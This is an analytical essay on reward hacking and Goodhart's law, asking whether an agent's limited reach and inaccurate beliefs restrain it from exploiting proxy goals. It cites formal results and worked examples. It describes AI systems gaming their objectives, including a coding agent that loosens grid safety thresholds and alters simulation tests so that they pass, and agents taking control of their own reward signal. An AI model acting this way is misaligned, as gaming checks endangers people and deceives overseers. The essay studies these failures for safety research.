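# Whether limited reach and inaccurate beliefs restrain an agent from exploiting its proxy goal

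## Proxies, exploits and what it takes to find one

Proxy exploitation means raising a measured score in a way that fails or harms the purpose behind the score. Researchers discuss it mainly in connection with artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, but it is older than computers. People who care about something complicated tend to measure something simpler. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Sven Neth forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, lists some familiar pairs: education and test scores, health and step counts, welfare and gross domestic product, good research and citation counts. The first item in each pair is the true objective, the outcome somebody wants, and the second is the proxy, the measurable stand-in. A designer who cannot write the true objective in a form a machine can use will train the machine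 on a proxy or instruct it to maximise one. Much of the machine-learning literature calls the resulting failures reward hacking or specification gaming.

To exploit its proxy goal, an agent needs the physical means, and it may also need knowledge or a great many attempts. Opinions differ on how much of each it needs, and therefore on whether having little influence over the world and inaccurate beliefs about it makes an agent safer.

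### A system scored on cancer cells

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), gives an example about cancer surgery. A system has seen surgeons cut out growths, and has seen a score for each operation, roughly the number of cancerous cells left in the patient. The system now has to treat patients itself. It can use a scalpel, as the surgeons did, or a laser, which removes growths much more effectively. It can also dissolve the patient in acid, which gets rid of the cancer cells very effectively.

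A system that uses the scalpel stays close to its examples and can do little better than the best surgeons in them. The laser and the acid both depart from the examples and score better as a result. The score alone gives no reason to prefer the laser, though Armstrong thinks a system could tell the two apart by checking for other things that usually accompany a good operation, such as the patient living for some years afterwards. Forbidding every departure from past practice would rule out the acid, but it would also rule out the laser, which any patient would welcome.

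### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone starts using it for control. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference entry on a web forum that hosts much of the discussion about alignment, restates the law for any proxy under optimisation pressure, which is how strongly something pushes the choice of behaviour towards a high proxy score and away from what the agent would otherwise have done. The entry illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory whose overseers counted the shoes it produced, and which soon made larger numbers of tiny, useless shoes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the effect is robust across a wide range of environments in reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by rewarding what it does.

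*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. In the regressional form, the proxy equals the true objective plus noise, so picking the highest scores also favors cases where noise raised the score. In the causal form, someone intervenes on the system and breaks the link that made the proxy informative, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In the adversarial form, another party with different goals responds to the measure, as in the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In the extremal form, selecting for a high score leads to situations where the old relation between proxy and objective no longer holds.

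The acid bath is an extremal case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways such cases arise. The first is model insufficiency, where the relation between proxy and objective was a simplification, roughly right for the ordinary cases it was based on. For instance, someone may have fitted a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms were too small to matter in the observed range. Selection on the fitted value then moves towards the range where those terms matter. The second is a change in regime, where even a correctly learned relation stops applying beyond a boundary. With *M* for the proxy and *G* for the true objective, they write this as *G* = *M* + *x* when *M* is at or below a threshold *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design tolerance, so readings at the top of its scale go with more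 damage than one would expect from the lower readings.

The number of cancer cells is a similar proxy. Among operations that surgeons perform, fewer remaining cells generally mean a healthier patient, because the surgeons were trying to keep the patient alive. But a treatment that destroyed the patient's body would also reduce the count to zero.

Regressional error is mild by comparison. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse*, named for the tendency of powerful optimisation to seek out upward errors in a proxy, considers a proxy and an objective that follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation. The option with the highest proxy value will be worth less than that value suggests, but it is still the best pick and probably a very good one. Extremal error carries no such assurance, but it requires something to move the situation to the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant say the importance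 of Goodhart effects in general depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. The party that moves the situation to the extreme need not be the one that chose the measure. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a "non-causal cobra effect", a regulator ties an agent's incentives to a metric and the agent's own selection then produces the extremal failure. A designer and a trained system are in a similar position.

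### When a rising proxy does harm

Raising the proxy score can raise true value, lower it, or raise it for a while and then lower it. Neth shows this with a small example in a framework that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. Suppose that true value is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best attainable state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, maximising it leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of about 4.25.

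Whether that is a disaster depends on the starting point. From *x* = *y* = 3, a total of 6, spare resources can first raise happiness to about 3.58, which also raises true value. After that, each further gain in happiness is smaller than the loss of beauty it causes, and the total falls to 4.25. From *x* = *y* = 2, a total of 4, the same end state is a slight improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, for a framework in which every feature uses up resources, that fully maximising the proxy drives each feature it omits to its lowest possible value. Neth objects that this shows harm only if the lowest possible value is low enough, and sometimes it isn't. In his example, the person who started from 2 and 2 avoids harm because beauty can fall only so far. The same can hold for a weak agent, because its reach, meaning the range of outcomes it can bring about with the actions open to it, limits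 how far it can lower a feature. A system that can only shave thin layers off a skin growth can't reduce the patient's health very far, however badly its designer chose the score, whereas a system with access to a tank of acid has practically no such limit.

A formal definition in current use also measures harm against a starting point. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes it over from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. It begins with a reference policy, π_ref, a policy being a rule for choosing actions, and with a proxy reward that has correlation *r* with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for that proxy, earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

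*J*(π, *R*_true) < *J*(π_ref, *R*_true)

Here *J* is a policy's expected reward. If the reference policy is what the surgeons do, dissolving patients is reward hacking, but successful laser surgery is not. The correlation describes only the kinds of operation that surgeons perform, so it can be high and still give no information about acid.

### Exploiting the proxy and misjudging it

The inequality compares only true rewards, so it does not show whether the proxy went up. Two different failures can therefore satisfy it. In proxy exploitation, the proxy score rises while the true objective suffers, as when the acid brings the cell count to zero. In the other failure, the system might inject a dye that it wrongly believes kills cancer cells, poisoning the patient and leaving the cell count unchanged.

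The system with the dye has made a mistake about its own goal and hasn't exploited anything, though the difference doesn't help the patient. The mistake comes from its world model, meaning its explicit or learned beliefs about what each action leads to. Choosing a plan because the world model wrongly rates it highly is called model exploitation, a slightly misleading name, since the agent gains nothing by it.

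LessWrong's entry on Goodhart's curse uses notation that distinguishes the two. *V* is what people truly value, *T* is the formal target the designers set, and *U* is the AI's current estimate of that target. A plan can look better than it is because *U* is too high relative to *T*, as with the dye, or because *T* is too high relative to *V*, as with the acid. Experience tends to close the gap between *U* and *T*, but not the gap between *T* and *V*, because the designers created that one. Better knowledge can therefore prevent one kind of failure while making the agent more capable of the other, so anyone who claims that ignorance makes an agent safer or more dangerous has to specify which failure they mean.

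### Ordinary and exotic exploits

Some exploits lie very close to the behaviour the designer wanted. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes a task in which an agent had to stack a red Lego block on another block. Rewarding the agent for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the floor does not suffice, because the agent can flip the block over instead. The same post shows a boat in the computer game Coast Runners that speeds around a marina collecting green blocks and never completes the course. Neither exploit requires an object or a skill from outside the task. The designers may well have failed to foresee these exploits, but a small variation on normal behaviour leads to them, which is what matters for this dispute.

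An exotic exploit is far from anything the designer considered or the agent was shown. The reference entry *Edge instantiation* gives a reason to expect such exploits from a strong enough optimiser: on many classes of problem, the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the solution space, where people see it as a very unnatural instance of what they had in mind, or as no instance at all. The standard example, also given in LessWrong's entry on Goodhart's curse, is a system trained on smiles as a proxy for happiness, for which the highest-scoring outcome is a world of tiny molecular smiley faces.

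The line between the two kinds is blurry and depends on the agent. Using acid is exotic for a system that has only ever used a scalpel, but it may be a small variation on what a system does already if it dispenses chemicals in the operating theatre.

### Four conditions

An agent carries out an exploit only if four conditions hold. The list is this report's own, not a finding from the literature, and is meant to help locate the disagreements.

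1. The exploit lies within the agent's reach. Without acid, or without any means of applying it, the system cannot dissolve anyone.
2. The exploit comes up as a candidate. Something has to generate the option, whether that is deliberate planning or random variation on an earlier behaviour.
3. The exploit gets a high score. The score can come from the agent's beliefs about what would happen, or from a real trial in which the behaviour takes place and the proxy is read off afterwards.
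4. The agent picks the exploit over honest work. Acid has to beat the laser as well as the scalpel, after any penalty for straying from what surgeons do.

The training process can generate and score behaviors, so a trained agent doesn't have to do this itself. In the Lego case, the agent didn't need to think about flipping the block and see the advantage. Training may have produced a flip among many other movements, and the reward then made flips more frequent.

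Two quantities govern how far such a process can get. Search power is the number of candidate behaviours the process generates and scores before it settles on one. Trial cost is the money, time or damage involved in testing one candidate. A failed flip in a simulator takes almost no money or time and does almost no damage. Testing acid on a patient kills the patient, and testing it in a simulator works only if somebody has built acid into the simulator. The final choice depends on optimisation pressure, which designers can adjust. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, the method that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on, adjusts this pressure by encouraging the learned policy to stay close to the reference policy when the proxy correlates only weakly with the true reward.

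The dispute is about which of these conditions a weak and ill-informed agent fails to meet. One view is that it fails several of them, because it lacks the reach for exotic exploits and, with a poor world model, neither thinks of them nor rates them highly when they do come up. The opposing view is that an agent doesn't need knowledge to generate or score candidates. It can generate them by blind variation and score them through real trials, and so stumble on an exploit it could never have predicted. Proponents of this view point out that the recorded cases cluster where search takes few resources. A third view is that inaccurate beliefs are themselves dangerous, because an agent that scores plans by its beliefs may mistakenly rate a harmful plan highly and prefer it to honest work. People on all sides can accept that an agent won't do what it has no means of doing. They disagree about how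 limited its reach must be for that to offer much reassurance, and about how its ignorance affects the risk.

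## The case that limited reach and poor knowledge hold exploitation back

Arguments from limited reach rest on fewer assumptions than arguments from ignorance, because an agent that merely doesn't know about an exploit could still come across it.

### When the available actions contain no exploit

Breakout is an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, uses it as an example of successful training on a proxy. An agent that learns to maximise the score picks up some clever tricks and plays well. The score isn't exactly what people want. Bricks at the back are worth more points, so a high-scoring agent tends to go for them first, even if the people watching would rather see the round end sooner. But this mismatch stays small however long the training lasts, because the agent's inputs and outputs confine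 it to the game, and the game has no perverse solution to find.

Steiner adds that this holds "barring bugs in the code", and that it doesn't carry over to large, complicated systems acting in the real world. Those systems have far more room for perverse solutions, and people find it hard to write down or evaluate what they want from them. The argument also needs some care within video games, because the boat race in Coast Runners is a closed world with a handful of controls and still contained a perverse solution. A small domain makes it possible that no exploit exists, and makes this easier to check, but doesn't guarantee it.

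Limited reach also caps the damage an agent can do, as with a machine that can only shave thin layers off a skin growth. The cap holds for any proxy goal, any beliefs and any amount of search. But it is reassuring only if someone can work out what the agent's worst policy would do, which is very hard for a system that writes and runs software.

A more ambitious argument concerns agents with moderate reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that fully optimising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest value, but it relies on the agent being able to vary the features freely within its resources. Real agents choose actions, and one action usually affects many features together. A system with only a scalpel can't easily remove cancer cells without also keeping the patient alive, because it has to cut carefully to do either. Separating effects that normally go together takes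 capability, and it takes more when the proxy includes more of what people value. If so, at each level of capability a proxy can be somewhat wrong without doing much harm, but the amount of error that is safe shrinks as capability grows.

This seems right as a description of many ordinary tasks, but the argument doesn't show how wide the margin is. Separating two features also sometimes takes little skill, as when there is a tank of acid in the operating theatre and the agent only has to open a valve.

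### What finite policy sets guarantee

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe regardless of how the agent goes about raising it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the agent has some pair of policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

*J*(π, *R*_true) < *J*(π′, *R*_true) and *J*(π, *R*_proxy) > *J*(π′, *R*_proxy)

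Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers true value. This test is stricter than Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which counts only policies that end up worse than a reference policy.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It can clean or leave each room, so it has eight policies. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise its proxy score by cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

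Skalse and colleagues prove that this safety disappears if an agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions continuously. The only unhackable proxies are then constant ones, which give the agent nothing to aim for, and those that rank all its policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, suppose the robot can clean each room with any probability, and the proxy still counts only the attic and the bedroom. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 but scores 0.5, while cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Confining the agent to nearly deterministic policies, or to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, doesn't restore the guarantee, because both sets still allow small continuous adjustments.

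With a finite set of policies, every true reward has some proxy that the agent cannot hack and that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that would reverse the order of some pair of policies. A pair has to tie before it reverses, and a reward that ties two policies while leaving the others in order never prefers a worse policy to a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The theorem fails with only two policies, for example, because their visit counts always lie on one line. If the true reward prefers one of them, any proxy that isn't constant either agrees completely or reverses the order. The same paper shows that the conditions behind the finite guarantee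 do not rule out model exploitation.

This supports the case for limited reach less than it may seem to. The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the designer may well have chosen a different one, as with the robot that cares only about the attic. A finite set of policies can also be very large. An agent facing 100 situations, with four actions in each, has 4^100 deterministic policies, or roughly 10^60, and the theorem covers all of them however much influence those actions have. The negative result applies even to a weak machine if it can vary the probabilities of its actions, although its worst policy may be harmless. The theorems depend on how varied an agent's policies are, which is related to its reach but not the same.

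The negative result is also weaker than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, since it counts every reversal, including ones an agent would never encounter. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing proxy would give it no credit for doing so. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They conclude that designers who optimise rewards must prevent hacking by limiting the set of policies or controlling the optimisation. A weak agent already has a limited set of policies, but its designers may not have chosen those limits with the proxy in mind.

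### Useless but benign

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument from ignorance. It studies "consequentialist" objectives, meaning those that score only outcomes. For example, such an objective might reward a system for each patient it cures, rather than for how closely each of its movements resembles a surgeon's. These objectives appeal to designers because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to produce one.

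An agent can be ignorant of both its environment and what people want, or of the goal alone. In the first case its policy is called uninformed, and the standard example is an untrained neural network. The best expected true value that an uninformed policy can achieve is called the contemporary value, *V*₀, because it represents the designer's situation before any AI is at work. In the second case the agent knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. The best expected true value in that case is called the primordial value.

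A humanoid robot whose movements are chosen by an untrained network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an untrained network's output would instead do everything in its power to bring about whatever arrangement of the world makes that output highest, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people live in. Marklund and colleagues call the performance of uninformed policies "useless but benign". They define catastrophe as true value below a threshold that lies between that performance and the lower value reached by maximising an untrained network's output.

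They also describe a coding agent that a utility company uses to maintain the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random may cause small hiccups, but it would need considerable skill just to get a code change accepted. A very capable agent could do much more damage if it maximised a proxy based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. On this account, the agent's competence is what makes it harmful. They also observe that most examples of reward hacking in earlier literature are benign, which fits the idea that those agents were too limited to do worse.

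The paper assumes, but does not prove, that uninformed policies are harmless. It says that in the settings it considers, the contemporary value lies far above the primordial one. That is reasonable where causing harm takes skill, as with the robot that falls over, but less so where a single wrong action is enough. The argument from ignorance therefore relies on an assumption about reach. A machine that presses buttons at random in a theatre with an acid valve on the control panel is dangerous because somebody has given it more reach than is safe for something so ignorant.

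### How much a safe proxy would have to convey

For a fully informed agent, Marklund and colleagues ask how much a proxy would have to convey about the true reward for the result to stay above the threshold. They measure this by mutual information, *I*, which gives a minimum for the number of bits the designer has to communicate. In slightly simplified notation, their first theorem is:

*I*(*R*_true; *R*_proxy) ≥ (1/*a*) × *D*(*v* ‖ *u*)

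Here *v* is the safety threshold. The quantity *u* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained that way, so it is close to zero if maximising an arbitrary reward nearly always turns out badly. *D* measures how far a coin that lands heads with probability *v* differs from one that does so with probability *u*:

*D*(*v* ‖ *u*) = *v* log(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))

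For small *u*, this grows roughly in line with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The remaining quantity, *a*, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent aiming at it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.

Attainability matters because the designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes the environment allows. In a simple case from the paper, every outcome receives a random label from 1 to *L*, and only the outcomes with one randomly chosen label are attainable. The proxy has to favour a safe outcome under every label, since any label could be the attainable one. This takes about *D* bits for one label and about *L* times as many for all *L* labels, where *L* is 1/*a*.

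For the coding agent, an outcome is a whole future record of requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than any designer could supply. If the designer supplies fewer bits than the plan needs, a sufficiently capable agent falls below the threshold, and the designer would do better with an uninformed policy.

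How prohibitive the bound is depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If the threshold is 0.5 and *u* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. Even if the most attainable outcome is attainable only one time in a billion, the bound is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is an ordinary amount of data. For the bound to reach terabytes for each entry in the plan, *u* has to be smaller than 2 to the power of minus several trillion. It could be that small if outcomes are raw recordings, since nearly all possible recordings would be noise.

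But the theorem depends mostly on another assumption, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one reveals nothing about any other. For example, knowing that patients dislike being dissolved on a Monday would not help an agent predict whether they dislike it on a Tuesday. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but *a* becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping needn't make *a* much larger. If the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

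That last condition seems doubtful for the groups people care about. "The patient recovers" covers very many detailed histories, and a capable agent can probably reach at least one of them in most environments. For such a group *a* would be close to 1, and the multiplier would nearly vanish. The paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work. The bound also applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes in advance, and the paper recommends research on systems that keep learning what people want while they act. The theorems establish that full knowledge can turn a modest error in the proxy into a catastrophe, but their conditions resemble some real tasks more than others.

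### Goldilocks' Law

The third theorem in the paper is the one most directly about restraint. It describes an agent that starts from a baseline distribution over policies, *P*₀, and pays a penalty for moving away from it. The agent chooses the distribution *P* that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward under *P*) − *D*(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

where *D* is now the divergence between the two distributions and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's baseline probability by an exponential factor:

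*P*_λ(π) = *P*₀(π) × exp(λ × *f*(π)) / *Z*

Here *f*(π) is the expected proxy reward of policy π, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the agent follows the baseline. As λ grows, it concentrates on the highest-scoring policies that the baseline contains.

Marklund and colleagues show that a suitable amount of pressure beats no pressure, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any budget of bits, however small, some proxy within that budget and some λ above zero give an expected true value above *V*₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. The fainter the copy, the fewer bits it conveys. As λ rises from zero, probability first shifts towards policies with above-average proxy scores. Because the noise is independent of the true reward, those policies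 are slightly better on average, so expected true value rises at first, even if it falls later.

An example with invented numbers, in which a medical system has three options, shows what can happen later. The theorem uses a uniform baseline over the best uninformed policies, but the formula holds for any baseline, and the example uses one that reflects what hospitals do.

| Option | Baseline probability | Proxy reward | True value |
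|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better treatment | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 1.0 | −1 |

At λ = 10, for instance, the formula multiplies the three baseline probabilities by e^5, e^8 and e^10. After division by their sum, standard care has a probability of 0.294, the better treatment 0.657 and the exploit 0.049. Expected true value is then 0.294 × 0.5 + 0.657 × 0.8 − 0.049, or about 0.62. The same calculation for other amounts of pressure gives:

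| λ | Probability of better treatment | Probability of exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.009 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.049 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.638 | 0.348 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

Moderate pressure mostly moves patients from standard care to the better treatment, because the better treatment starts out a hundred times more likely than the exploit. More pressure removes that advantage. True value peaks at a λ of about 9 and falls below its starting level at about 14. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in some experiments, where true reward rose and then suddenly collapsed.

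If the exploit has a baseline probability of exactly zero, as it would for an agent with no means of carrying it out, no amount of pressure will make the agent choose it, and true value rises towards 0.8 as pressure increases. Making the exploit rare offers much less protection. In the example, the exploit overtakes the better treatment at a λ of about 23, and making it a thousand times rarer raises that point only to about 58. The advantage from a higher score grows exponentially with λ, so the crossover point rises only with the logarithm of the rarity.

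Quantilizers, which Steiner discusses, apply the restraint differently, by picking at random among the baseline options that pass some cutoff on the proxy. If the medical system chooses from the top tenth of its baseline, it selects the exploit 1% of the time and expected true value is about 0.78. Choosing from the top hundredth raises the exploit's share to 10% and lowers the value to 0.62, and choosing from the top thousandth means it always selects the exploit. Steiner objects that a random choice from the top 20%, or even the top 1%, is weak optimisation for problems that people find hard. He also warns that mild optimisation becomes much less mild when a system repeats it.

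Goldilocks' Law supports the view that restraint can prevent exploitation and still leave something useful, but it doesn't show that a weak agent's natural limits provide the right amount of restraint. Under the theorem, a suitable λ exists, but a designer would have to find it without being able to measure true value directly. An agent limited by a small budget or a short training run could be at 5, where it does some good, or at 20, where it does harm.

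The agent in the theorem also has accurate knowledge, since it evaluates every policy using the true environment, and only the penalty holds it back. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the two usual ways to restrain a system, keeping it close to a baseline policy and stopping its training early, both amount to limiting how much it learns about its environment. But an agent that has learned little may also hold false beliefs, and the formula has no term for them.

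### Knowing some things and not others

These theorems therefore cover agents that know nothing and agents that know everything, with or without a penalty. The dispute is mostly about agents with partial knowledge, and for them it matters a great deal which facts are missing.

A variant of the medical example shows this. λ stays at 20, but the system chooses by its beliefs about the proxy, which may be wrong. If it knows how well the better treatment scores but believes that the exploit scores no better than standard care, expected true value is about 0.79, far above the fully informed system's 0.17. If it knows about the exploit but wrongly believes that the better treatment scores only 0.5, expected true value is about −0.93. Each system is wrong about one of the three options, and by a comparable amount. Either system could also engage in model exploitation, as with the poisonous dye.

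An agent's ignorance is therefore reassuring only if agents tend to learn about exploits last. There is some reason to expect this for exotic exploits, because an agent has little evidence about their effects but plenty about ordinary treatments and small improvements on them. This reasoning doesn't apply to exploits that are close to normal behaviour.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) predicts that an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes may have an incentive to take control of its own reward. This prediction is useful here because it requires so much of the agent. The incentive arises when people send the agent a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent concludes that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion. The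 medical system, for example, could suppose that its goal is healthy patients or a low number in the hospital's records, since both explain every reward it has received so far. It could tell them apart by altering a record once and seeing whether the reward followed.

Their argument relies on six assumptions, and a weak or ill-informed agent can fall short of each of them.

| Assumption | An agent for which it fails |
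|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | A system that never considers where its score comes from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them | A system that repeats trained behaviour and never experiments |
| It has no large bias against the hypothesis that the reward signal is the goal | A chess program that has seen nothing but chess boards |
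| Experiments to tell the hypotheses apart are possible and cheap | A system that cares only about the next few minutes, most of which a test would use up |
| With a rich enough range of actions, it can probably achieve whatever no theoretical argument rules out | A system confined to a sealed room, with a run that ends if anything threatens the seal |
| It will probably beat a less capable opponent where winning is possible | A system that people can reliably outwit and switch off |

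Cohen has since defended the assumptions on his own, using the chess program as his example. For that program, "the world is a chess board" is a much simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that holds the result, so it has little reason to consider the second. He also argues that the ability that makes an agent competent leads it to this kind of exploitation. An agent that can master an unfamiliar video game within fifty attempts has to test ideas about what produces reward, and doing so leads it to consider the reward signal itself. This supports the case for ignorance as a restraint, since an agent too limited to form such ideas would neither master the game nor find the exploit. Cohen doesn't expect human-level AI to pose an existential risk, except by helping to create something more advanced.

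But he doubts that developers will leave the gaps in place. Useful work mostly happens in the real world, so he expects advanced agents to model it, often using ready-made world models. He also expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

If an assumption on the checklist fails, the prediction no longer follows, but the agent may still exploit its proxy in some other way. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that works out how its reward is delivered and then interferes with the delivery, but the boat in Coast Runners didn't need a model of where its points came from to keep circling the marina.

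## The case that search, not knowledge, finds exploits

The boat in Coast Runners did not need such a model because it tried many ways of steering during training, which reinforced the ones that scored. People who doubt that ignorance restrains an agent think many exploits arise this way.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the general claim behind this view. LessWrong's entry on Goodhart's curse derives the claim from Goodhart's law and an older result in decision analysis, the optimiser's curse. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the winning estimate is probably too high, because an upward error helps an option win.

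Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one of the options they know least about. In the entry's example, five of the ten options are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest estimate belongs to a −$20 option about 90% of the time and averages close to $100.

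Goodhart's curse applies the same reasoning to the errors in a proxy, and a wider search has more errors to select from. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a policy in whatever direction raises the score, implicitly selects from an enormous space of policies without examining them one by one, and it follows upward errors in the same way.

How much a wider search matters depends on how the errors are distributed. If all the options are equally good and their errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 options has an average error of about 3.2, and the best-scoring of a million has an average error of about 4.9. Searching a thousand times more widely therefore increases the error by only about 50%. But if one option in a million has an error of 100, a search through 1,000 options will almost certainly miss it, while a search through ten million will almost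 certainly find it. The acid bath is a rare and very large error, so the amount of search matters a great deal for exploits like it.

LessWrong's entry concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and it illustrates the difficulty with smiles. Making people truly happy would increase the number of smiles, though perhaps to only one in 10^30 of the number possible, whereas maximising smiles would produce no happiness. So a proxy can score above average at the best outcome and still score highest at a worthless one.

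### What a trial supplies

Yudkowsky's argument concerns a powerful agent, which would usually also know a great deal, but it relies only on selection, which can happen without knowledge. A planner with a good world model can work out that acid would bring the cell count to zero. A blind searcher can't work this out in advance, but it will find out if it applies acid to a patient and reads the count.

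Trials also protect the searcher from a mistake that a planner can make. The system that wrongly believes its dye will change the count injects the dye because of that belief. A blind searcher would inject it once, see no change and try something else. But trials can't correct errors in the proxy itself, and the search selects for actions that exploit those errors.

Some invented figures show how far trials can replace knowledge. If a fraction *p* of candidates are exploits, and the search draws candidates independently, the chance that *n* trials include at least one exploit is

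1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of candidates that are exploits | Chance of finding one in 1,000 trials | In 1 million trials | In 10 million trials | Average trials to the first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | 99.995% | 1 million |
| One in a thousand | 63% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 1,000 |

An agent in the second row knows enough about where exploits lie to raise the rate at which its trials find one a thousandfold, so it needs a thousandth as many trials. Knowledge and search are substitutes here. Each doubling of the rate halves the number of trials needed, so about ten bits of relevant information cut that number by 99.9%.

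Whether the saving matters depends on the cost of each trial. At 0.01 cents a trial, the blind search costs about $100 on average and the informed one about 10 cents. Ignorance is hardly a restraint at that price, since almost anybody can afford $100. At $100 a trial, the searches cost about $100 million and $100,000, so ignorance probably rules the search out. Limits other than money can also end a search. A hospital would stop a system that tried random treatments long before it reached its millionth patient.

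By the same formula, a short record with no exploits is weak evidence that a longer search would find none. If 1,000 trials produce no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), and at that rate 10,000 trials would almost certainly produce one.

Most real searches build on whatever has scored well so far rather than drawing candidates independently, which can make them far faster. Suppose an exploit requires 20 switches to be in the right positions. If only the full combination affects the score, blind search needs about a million trials on average. If each correct switch raises the score a little, the search can test each switch separately and leave it where it scores best, so the proxy guides it to the exploit in about 20 trials.

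But with 60 switches and no credit for partial success, blind search needs about 10^18 trials, which would cost more than $100 trillion even at 0.01 cents each. This seems to me the best reason to think that an ignorant agent can't find some exotic exploits. Building molecular smiley faces takes a very long series of correct steps, and the early ones don't increase the number of smiles.

A search often has to find an exploit only once. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how, when programs evolve in a population, one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, and its descendants spread until further search is pointless.

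### Evolution without foresight

Digital evolution is a good test of these ideas because it involves so little knowledge. A computer copies candidate designs, alters the copies at random, scores them with a fitness function and lets the best ones reproduce. Nothing in this loop predicts what an alteration will do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, many about exploits, from researchers who use such methods.

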